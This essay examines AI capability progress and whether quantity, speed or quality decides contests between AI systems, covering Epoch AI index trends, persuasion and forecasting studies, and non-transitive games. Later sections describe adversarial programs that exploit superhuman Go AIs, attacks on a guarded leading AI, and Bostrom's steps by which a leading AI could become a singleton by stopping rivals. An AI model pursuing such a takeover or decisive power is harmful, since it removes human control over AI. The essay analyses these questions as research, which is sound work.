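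In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use complexity science to examine claims about emergent abilities. They think a curve of test scores can't settle whether an ability is emergent, because researchers also need to find a simpler description of the network's internal workings and show that it predicts the network's behaviour. The angles are one such description, since anyone who knows about them can predict the answers without looking at the network's parameters. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and say researchers haven't yet applied it to most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list.

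### Larger models or new methods?

A jump can come from a larger model or a new method, and sometimes it requires both. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers only if the model had about 100 billion parameters or more. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but helped much larger ones. Another team soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design, so the ability had no fixed size threshold.

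The Chinese company DeepSeek provides an unusually clear example of a gain from a new method. It released a conventional model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, less than a month later. Both started from the same pretrained network. DeepSeek then trained R1 to reason at length using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted many problems and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers.

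V3 scores 133.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and R1 scores 139.7. Epoch AI's estimates imply that R1 took only about 18% more computing power to train than V3. Conventional models were improving by about six points a year, so the new method added roughly a year's progress. But R1 also uses far more computing power to answer a question, so part of its advantage comes from extra thinking time.

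### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration, although the two figures give about 85%. The uncertainty is large because only 17 models set a record in the period. The later rate could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the change could have come any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI compared a line with one bend to a straight line, but not to a smooth exponential curve, so the analysis is much better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up suddenly.

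The timing counts against reasoning models, the obvious explanation, because OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after that whole range of dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes a stronger case for them. On three of four measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning and conventional models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as conventional ones. With data up to September 2026, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year on the index, and the others by 6.

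The figure of six combines a slow period and a fast one, though. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best conventional model eleven months later scored 126.5. But from April 2024 to February 2025, the record for conventional models rose from 127.6 to 137.6, a rate of about 11 points a year. These scores have wide margins of error, and later conventional models may have benefited from what developers learned by building reasoning models. Even so, reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

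GPT-4.5, the last of those conventional models, also scored slightly higher than o1-preview and o1-mini. So on this index, conventional models matched the first reasoning models within six months, although newer reasoning models were already several points ahead.

It's even harder to say how much reinforcement learning contributed. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more of it at about the same time as they let models write out their reasoning and use more computing power on each answer. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easier because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The concentration of faster progress in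 mathematics and programming suggests that reinforcement learning contributed a good deal, and that progress in work that is harder to check may have sped up less than progress on the index.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the index's scale because, as Lewis argues, equal steps on the index needn't be equal gains in capability.

### Smooth averages and sharp rises

A smooth average can hide sudden changes. Suppose an index averages scores for 100 abilities, and each week a different ability jumps from 0 to 100 overnight. The index will rise by one point a week.

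Epoch AI's trend line, fitted before GPT-6 Astra's release, gives an index score of 165.3 for the release date, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Astra scored 166. But on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7%, when the best score six months earlier had been 0.5%. The index score doesn't show this gain, or that Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

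The sharp rise on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove that Astra thinks in a new way. A player has to get many moves right in a row, so a moderate improvement in each move could raise the score a lot, as in the 30-step task. The score also depends heavily on the software that connects a model to the games.

Jumps haven't given any developer a lasting lead on the index either. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led for about a year, but that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with each leader typically staying on top for about seven weeks. New leaders now appear more often but improve on the previous leader by less.

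### How to recognise a qualitative gain

The most direct test is to give the old system more resources and see whether it catches up. Suppose the old system gets 90% of steps right and the new one gets 99%. On a 30-step task where someone can check the final answer, the old system needs about 31 attempts to match the new one's chance of success in a single attempt, so the gap is quantitative. On a 300-step task, the new system succeeds about 5% of the time, and the old one would need nearly three trillion attempts to match it. If someone can check each step separately, though, two attempts per step bring the old system up to 99%.

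Researchers should measure how the extra resources the old system needs to match the new one grow as tasks get harder. If ten times as much computing power is enough at every level of difficulty, the gain is quantitative. If the old system needs ten times as much on easy tasks, a thousand times on harder ones and a million times on the hardest, the gain is qualitative in the practical sense. If its score levels off however much computing power it gets, that would suggest a strict gap, though no experiment could rule out that an even larger amount would work.

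*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump remains with different scoring, questions and prompts, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. If disabling that mechanism removes the new ability but leaves the others intact, the system probably has something its predecessor lacked.

For ARC-AGI-3, this would mean retesting the best models of March 2026 on new games, with the same software as Astra and perhaps a thousand times the original budget. If they came close to Astra's score, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would be fast quantitative progress. If they still scored around 1%, that result would be much better evidence of a qualitative gain than the rise itself.

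## Can more speed and more copies replace better thinking?

A company whose AI thinks less well than a rival's can buy more computers and use them to run its AI faster, give it longer to think or run more copies of it. Whether this closes the gap depends on how much extra computing power is needed to make up for a given difference in quality. Researchers have measured this for a few tasks.

### Direct and indirect reach

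Bostrom thinks his three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning what each can do as it is, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. For example, a fast mind could spend a thousand years of its own time on AI research and design a better thinker, and a better thinker could design faster chips.

Systems that can already do AI research could plausibly design a better mind in time, but a million chimpanzees couldn't, however fast they thought. Even for capable systems, the work could take years. If a collective needs three years to design a mind as good as the one its rival has today, it will be behind for those three years, and the rival may have a better one by then.

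In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace suggests drawing curves for each task to show how performance rises with speed, numbers and quality. Her example is finding a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would be only a bit faster than one, depending on how much their times vary. She gives no figure for better thinking, because it isn't obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean.

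The benefit of adding searchers can depend heavily on how much search times vary. Suppose a search takes ten minutes on average. If it always takes between eight and twelve minutes, with every time equally likely, the fastest of ten people will need about 8.4 minutes on average. But if finding the fact is pure luck, so that someone who has searched for five minutes is no closer than someone who has just started, the fastest of ten will need one minute on average. Ten people are then as fast as one person working at ten times the speed, though a librarian who knows where to look might be faster still.

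One reader of Grace's post was pessimistic about human collectives. Using four lists of important advances, the reader calculated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Another reader replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. In research on graphene, a form of carbon, the first prize-winning experiment was fairly simple, but a few years later it was "insanely hard" to do an experiment worth publishing. On that view, progress would have slowed without the extra scientists. The figures can't settle the matter, partly because people may list a similar number of "important" advances for any period.

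### Training against search in a board game

Games allow cleaner measurements. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. More training makes a network better at judging positions, while more search lets it examine more possible continuations before it moves.

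On the largest board, using ten times as much computing power in training replaced about 15 times as much in search. At that rate, a network with one unit of training and 225 units of search plays about as well as one with 100 units of training and one of search. So in this game, a network with worse judgement can make up for it by searching longer.

The exchange works only within limits. Each network's strength levels off as its search grows, and no search can be smaller than a single position. All the networks also learned by the same method, so the rate may not apply to systems that work differently.

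Strength rose smoothly. Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, which might have indicated that a network had achieved a key insight. A player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time. Jones points out that the win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number won. He warns that these results could be specific to Hex.

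A developer pays for training once but for search at every move, so the cheaper option depends on how many moves the system will play. Suppose training costs as much as the search for 10,000 moves of play. Ten times as much training would add the cost of another 90,000 moves of search but cut the search cost per move by 14/15, so it would pay for itself after about 96,000 moves. A company with millions of users should therefore train a better model, while a rival with one important problem may do better to spend its money on search.

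### Trying again

A simple way to use more computing power with a language model is to give it the same problem many times. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The average score on a single attempt doesn't show how much repeated attempts will help. Both models in the table solve 10% of problems on the first try.

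| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 20% on half the problems, none on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |

Real models seem closer to the second row. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an older model, GPT-5 Pro, attempted 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. It solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in total, so it solved four in both runs. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, the two runs would have had fewer than one solved problem in common on average.

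Repetition also helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the same wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts will include at least one right answer 97% of the time, and a reliable way to check would identify it. Without a check, the obvious method is to take the most common answer, which with a thousand copies will almost always be wrong.

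METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, describes a way to express the exchange in money. Researchers set a target score and find the least they must spend on running each model to reach it. If one model reaches the target for $10 and another for $1,000, the better model is worth a hundredfold increase in budget on that test. If the weaker model's score levels off below the target, no budget is large enough to reach it.

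### Sixty-eight open problems

A recent test compares the effect of better models with that of bigger budgets on real research problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results of five models that had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

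Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different set-ups. The table includes the original run.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The goal of Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find a set of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, with the largest number as small as possible. Erdős thought the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved him wrong in the original run, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, left this solution out of the score because it cost more than $300. They had underestimated Astra's prices, so its attempts ran over the intended limit, and they corrected for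 this afterwards.

Two successes against none are weak evidence about which model is better. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, a given one of the models would have solved both about a quarter of the time. The repeat attempts are much stronger evidence. After the original run, Astra solved problem 74 five more times and problem 126 three more times, with no failures and never for more than $271. The other four models had all failed on both problems. If these sixteen attempts had all had the same chance of success, all eight successes would be Astra's only about once in 13,000 times. So a better model could solve each of these two problems for under $300, while the others couldn't solve either for $300.

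However, nobody reported giving the other models $3,000 or $30,000 per problem, so the results don't show how much extra spending they would have needed to match the better model.

They do show how much Astra itself gained from extra spending. The original run cost roughly $20,000 and solved three problems, counting problem 1. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved only two more. On 56 of the unsolved problems, Astra made 172 attempts and none succeeded. If each attempt had had even a 2% chance, there would have been a 97% chance of at least one success. But Astra made only two to five attempts per problem, and a one-in-a-thousand chance would still be useful to someone who could afford thousands of attempts.

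Requiring a Lean proof also makes success more expensive. Epoch AI mentions an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Some of the failed attempts may have found a correct idea but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). These included some that Astra had failed to solve, but the count doesn't show whether better models or bigger budgets explain the new solutions.

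### A superintelligence without a genius

Genewein and colleagues argue that quantity could be enough for superintelligence. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems. They find it hard to deny that this would be a superintelligence, even though no single system would be cleverer than a person. They see the main question as whether developers can keep adding computing power for long enough.

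They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of this growth would multiply it by ten billion, so a developer that can run one copy of an AI today could then run more copies than there are people. Developers can also copy an AI with everything it has learned. The copies can share information so quickly that an AI chief executive could, in a sense, talk to every employee, and the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

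A million systems that each think a hundred times faster than a person would do 100 million years of thinking in a year. If they were as good as experts and the work could be divided perfectly, they would finish the 100,000 years of expert work in Genewein and colleagues' benchmark for an ASI in about nine hours.

Human organisations also struggle to divide work, so imperfect division puts a collective of copies at less of a disadvantage against people than it might seem. Cases where one brilliant person would outdo any number of average ones are harder, as with the average physicists and general relativity. An ASI has to beat the best that a large human group could achieve, including the work of its best member, and a million copies of a system at the median human level might not do that in theoretical physics. The copies could have enough time to become better physicists, but the collective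 would then be relying on a gain in quality.

### Work that can't be divided

If a fraction *s* of a job consists of steps that each depend on the one before, *N* copies can finish it at most

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

times as fast as one copy. When 1% of the work is like this, a hundred copies can be about 50 times as fast as one, but a million can be only 100 times as fast. Making every copy ten times faster would speed up the dependent steps too, though not any experiment that the copies have to wait for.

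*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team to test how much the type of task matters. It used models from three companies and gave single agents and teams the same total computing power. On financial analysis, which divides easily, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

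Teams of agents also amplified errors, by a factor of 17.2 when members worked separately with nobody checking and 4.4 when they had a central coordinator. Once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems, adding agents tended to make results worse.

These experiments divided a fixed budget among more agents, so each agent had less to work with. A developer who pays for a million extra copies doesn't face that trade-off, so the losses on planning might be smaller. But extra agents still have to communicate. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and a thousand can form almost 500,000. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams made up of copies of one model. The amount of text the agents processed grew with the square of the team's size. Performance rose at first, then fell as repetition and conflicting arguments distracted the agents. On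 logical reasoning, one model's accuracy dropped by about 27% when the team grew from one agent to eight.

Better organisation reduces this overhead. A thousand agents who all report to one coordinator need only a thousand links, although the coordinator may become a bottleneck. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that larger teams eventually brought diminishing returns, and that limiting who communicates with whom helped to control the overhead. The coding company Cursor did get a swarm of agents to build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but, according to Lin in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, "fell far short of polished software".

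### Copies that agree too much

When many copies attempt the same problem, they help only if they think of different things. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* agents are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent agents, and a million are worth two.

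In one study, teams of up to 30 copies of an AI model answered questions, read one another's answers and revised their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before communicating, and 30 of them gave hardly more variety than one. On arithmetic problems, 30 copies that only reconsidered their own answers were equivalent to about six independent agents, while 30 that debated were equivalent to 1.8. Debate improved many answers, but mostly because the copies thought again. They did about as well when the answers they were shown as coming from other agents were actually answers to unrelated questions.

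Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may behave differently. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of problem 74. They also found three among its four proofs of problem 126. Agreement between copies also does no harm when each has a different task, since a thousand identical clerks can process a thousand files.

Only mixing different models helped much in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests. This may give a leader's rivals an advantage. If three companies pooled their AIs, they might get more independent ideas from a thousand agents than the leader gets from a thousand copies of one model.

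### When quantity is enough

The table applies these results to a few kinds of work, for a system that is somewhat worse than its rival.

| Task | More speed | More copies |
|---|---|---|
| Search a million contracts for a clause | Helps | Helps about as much |
| Find a proof that software can check | Helps | Helps if each attempt has a real chance |
| Plan a long series of dependent moves | Helps | Helps little |
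| Make a forecast nobody can check for ten years | Helps up to a point | Repeats shared mistakes |
| Run a year-long medical trial | Doesn't shorten it | Allows more trials at once, given enough patients |

Quantity can replace quality when the weaker system has a reasonable chance of success on each part of a job, the results are easy to check, and the parts don't depend much on one another. If the parts depend on one another, speed is a better substitute than copies. When the system has practically no chance of success, or nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, extra attempts are mostly wasted.

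A developer in that last position can still use its speed and copies to build a better AI, the indirect route Bostrom describes. Parts of AI research suit this approach, because many agents can try different ideas and use test scores to find which ones work. But Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast AI researchers would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. The developer would therefore need enough computing power for both the researchers and the experiments, and would have to finish before the leader's advantage became decisive.

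## Can a superhuman system still be beaten?

A developer with a weaker AI doesn't always have to catch up with the leader. On some tasks, a much better thinker would do only slightly better because there is so little room for improvement. Other tasks leave plenty of room, but no player beats all the others, and a weaker player can win by finding what the leader handles badly.

### Are people already close to the limit?

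In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many others, they think, most of the remaining error is due to chance, and people already perform near the limit. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says both predictions have already been falsified or soon will be.

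### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested leading AI models against several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

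The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Professional canvassers also took part, and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
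| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed the gap slightly, but even the best individual was still an estimated four points behind the AI.

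The AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached group. A team of debaters, or one debater with prepared paragraphs to paste in, might have matched the AI at full speed. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't test this because they disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. They also tested only text chats between strangers, and people may be more persuasive face to face or with friends.

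In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But donating part of a £1 bonus is hardly against anyone's interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests in which people lose little by being persuaded.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect any effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating.

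These results are strong evidence that expert humans aren't close to the limit of how much text can change opinions. They don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, or show how much further AI could go. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, so tripling the number of claims was associated with a gain of about four points. If tripling it again added another four points, the AI would need more than a hundred claims, in nearly 6,000 words. Most people would take over twenty minutes to read that much, and the typical conversation lasted fourteen.

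### The Metaculus Cup

The contest between humans and AI is closer in forecasting. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

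Hundreds of entrants took part, but they weren't necessarily the best forecasters, and all the questions resolved within about four months. The result is also weak evidence of how AI compares with people working without it, because human forecasters already use AI for research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

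Metaculus ran a stricter contest that summer between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points per question. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. If the professionals had been no better than the bots, they would have had only about a 4% chance of taking the top four places, so the best individuals may still be slightly ahead.

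The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The paper also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which matters because a system that copies the market can at best match it.

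AI may also be weaker at questions that matter more to governments, such as how a new policy would change crime rates. Experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

So the forecasting prediction still holds, but only barely. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people with AI to help them. This is almost true by definition, since a person with access to an AI can always copy its answer, so a better test would be whether the person improves on that answer.

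### How much room is left?

A tie between people and AI at forecasting could mean that both have reached the limit, or that AI happened to be passing the human level in the summer of 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best humans at about 70%. It estimates the limit by comparison with past advances, including chess, where programs can now beat top players even after giving them a head start worth 2.4 pawns.

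Suppose a prediction market gives many events a 50% chance. The essay estimates that the best possible forecaster would give the events that happen an average probability of between 54% and 62%. These estimates are rough, as the essay says, and 54% sounds disappointing.

But a forecaster that averages 54% can still have a large advantage. Suppose half the events have a 64% chance and the other half 36%, and the forecaster can tell which are which. Of the events that happen, it will have given 64% to about two thirds and 36% to the rest, which averages 54%. It could also keep paying 50 cents for bets worth 64 cents. A slightly better player can therefore take a great deal of money from its rivals even when a task leaves little room for greater accuracy.

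### Limits set by the task

Some limits apply to any mind. If someone thinks of a whole number from one to a million, a child who keeps halving the range can find it with 20 yes-or-no questions, and no strategy can guarantee finding it with fewer. If two people encrypt a message with a truly random key as long as the message, keep the key secret and never reuse it, nobody else can work out the message, because every text of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. No signal can travel from London to Sydney in less than about a twentieth of a second, because nothing is faster than light.

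In some games, even perfect play can't guarantee a win. In 2007 computer scientists proved that draughts, on the standard 8×8 board, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a superintelligence couldn't beat a program that plays it perfectly. In Connect Four the first player can always force a win, so a superintelligence that moved second would lose to a perfect program.

Forecasts of chaotic systems work only so far ahead because small errors grow. Suppose an error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches one unit. If the initial measurements are accurate to a thousandth of a unit, the forecast lasts ten days. Each thousandfold improvement in accuracy adds only ten more days, however clever the forecaster is.

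Weather may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. If an error's last doubling takes a week, the one before it half a week, the one before that a quarter of a week, and so on, the total never reaches two weeks. Better instruments then hardly help. Hindustan Times puts the actual limit for weather forecasts at about 15 days.

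Genewein and colleagues stress that even an AI far beyond the human level wouldn't be omnipotent. It might still be unable to cure ageing, for example, or to rearrange matter at will. But they warn that limits on the hardest cases seldom show how well an approximation can do. One example is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the best route. Yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest.

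This example is also a reason not to expect too much from a superintelligence, which could shorten that route by at most 0.05%. An approximation can be so good that the theoretical limit is unimportant, and a better thinker then has hardly any room to improve on it.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Even in a game with plenty of room for skill, there may be no player who beats everyone. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so none of the three is the strongest. Mathematicians call such a relation non-transitive.

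A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move at random, with equal chances, can't lose on average to anyone, but can't win on average either, even against a child who always plays rock. To take advantage of the child, the player has to choose paper more often, and then a third person could win on average by playing scissors. So a strategy that is safe against every opponent may differ from the one that does best against weak opponents.

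The same can happen with abilities. Suppose three systems compete in pairs, and whichever is better at two of the three abilities wins.

| | Planning | Negotiation | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 60 | 53 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 20 | 50 |

Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, compete at planning, negotiation and hacking. A has the best average, but B beats it at negotiation and hacking. C beats B at planning and negotiation, and A beats C at planning and hacking. If whichever system is better at two of the three skills always wins, A will lose to B every time despite its higher average.

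Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied how common such cycles are in games people play, such as noughts and crosses and StarCraft II. They picture a game's players as an upright spinning top. Its height represents general skill, and its width represents the variety of styles at each level that beat one another in cycles. In the wide middle, players of similar skill can have very different results depending on whom they meet. Towards the upper tip, where play is nearly perfect, there are fewer mistakes to exploit and the cycles disappear.

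On this picture, a system that keeps improving should eventually become very hard to beat, but it can be far above humans without being near the tip.

### The Go player that lost to amateurs

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its defeats. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

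The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, and KataGo beats the amateurs. This cycle is more extreme than rock, paper, scissors because the players are so far apart in general skill.

The adversary let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring, while the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move made the trick work less often, but the adversary still won most games. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

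A program can have such a flaw and still play at a superhuman level. As a rough illustration, suppose it makes 150 moves per game and blunders fatally in one position in a million. Against ordinary opponents, it would lose about one game in 6,700 this way, but an opponent who knows how to reach one of those positions could win nearly every time. Leike and Hutter proved that, for any given policy, one can construct an environment that punishes it. In Go, an opponent trained with fairly little compute was enough to exploit such a flaw.

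### Do the weaknesses shrink?

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. One version of KataGo had been trained on positions that people constructed to illustrate the attack. Another had been trained in repeated rounds, in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The third program used a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks. But Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which won roughly 80 to 90% of their games against each of the three programs, mostly with variations on the ring.

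Extra skill and known countermeasures therefore weren't enough, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. In the calculation above, removing 99% of the fatal positions through further training would barely change the program's ordinary results, and an adversary would still need to reach only one of those left. The attack should take more effort as the remaining positions become rarer and harder to reach, but we can't tell how much more from the average score.

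KataGo was an unusually easy target in one way, because it had no way to detect that it kept losing in the same way. A superintelligence could change its approach after the first defeat, or consider why an opponent was playing so strangely. It could also search for its own weaknesses before a rival did, with far more computing power. The repeated rounds of training were meant to do this and missed the variations that the next adversary found, but a system that understood why it lost might do better.

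The adversary also needed a huge number of practice games. A rival with a stolen copy of the leading AI, or unrestricted access to it, might practise in private until it found an attack that worked. If it had to learn during the real contest, it might lose everything on its first attempt. How easily a superhuman system can be beaten therefore depends partly on how well its owners guard it.

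## Does a singleton need an unrivalled intelligence?

One way to protect a leading AI from rivals is to stop others from finishing theirs. In Bostrom's 2014 book, this is the last of five steps from the first superintelligence to a singleton. The table shows which steps require intelligence to be a single scale, and which require the leader's advantage to be qualitative.

| Step | Single scale | Qualitative gap |
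|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can become more intelligent | Not needed | Not needed |
| 2. Each gain speeds up the next | Not needed if abilities help one another improve | Not needed |
| 3. The leader's margin widens | Needed to say how many times better the leader is | Not needed, but would make the margin harder to close |
| 4. Intelligence turns into power | Not needed if the leader is ahead in the abilities that decide the contest | Needed only if rivals have far more hardware |
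| 5. The leader stops rivals from catching up | Not needed | Not needed if the leader acts in time |

No step requires a mind that is better than every rival at everything. A leader that is worse than its rivals at poetry and translation can still form a singleton if it is ahead in AI research, and then in whatever decides the contest. The first step is the least controversial, because developers already make AI more capable and only one ability has to improve. The other four steps are disputed.

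### Gains that speed up further gains

Bostrom's equation for growth, as Thorstad sets it out, is

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. Once AIs do the research themselves, every gain adds to optimisation power. The equation treats intelligence as one quantity, but two separate skills can also improve each other, as in the earlier example of programming and experiment design.

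Thorstad expects recalcitrance to rise as well. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up its rate of progress only by putting in far more people and money.

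He also warns that fast growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model implied that it would be infinite by 2026. But the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Rising difficulty slows growth only if it rises faster than the research effort. Suppose that whenever AI becomes twice as capable it does research twice as fast, and that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. But if each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

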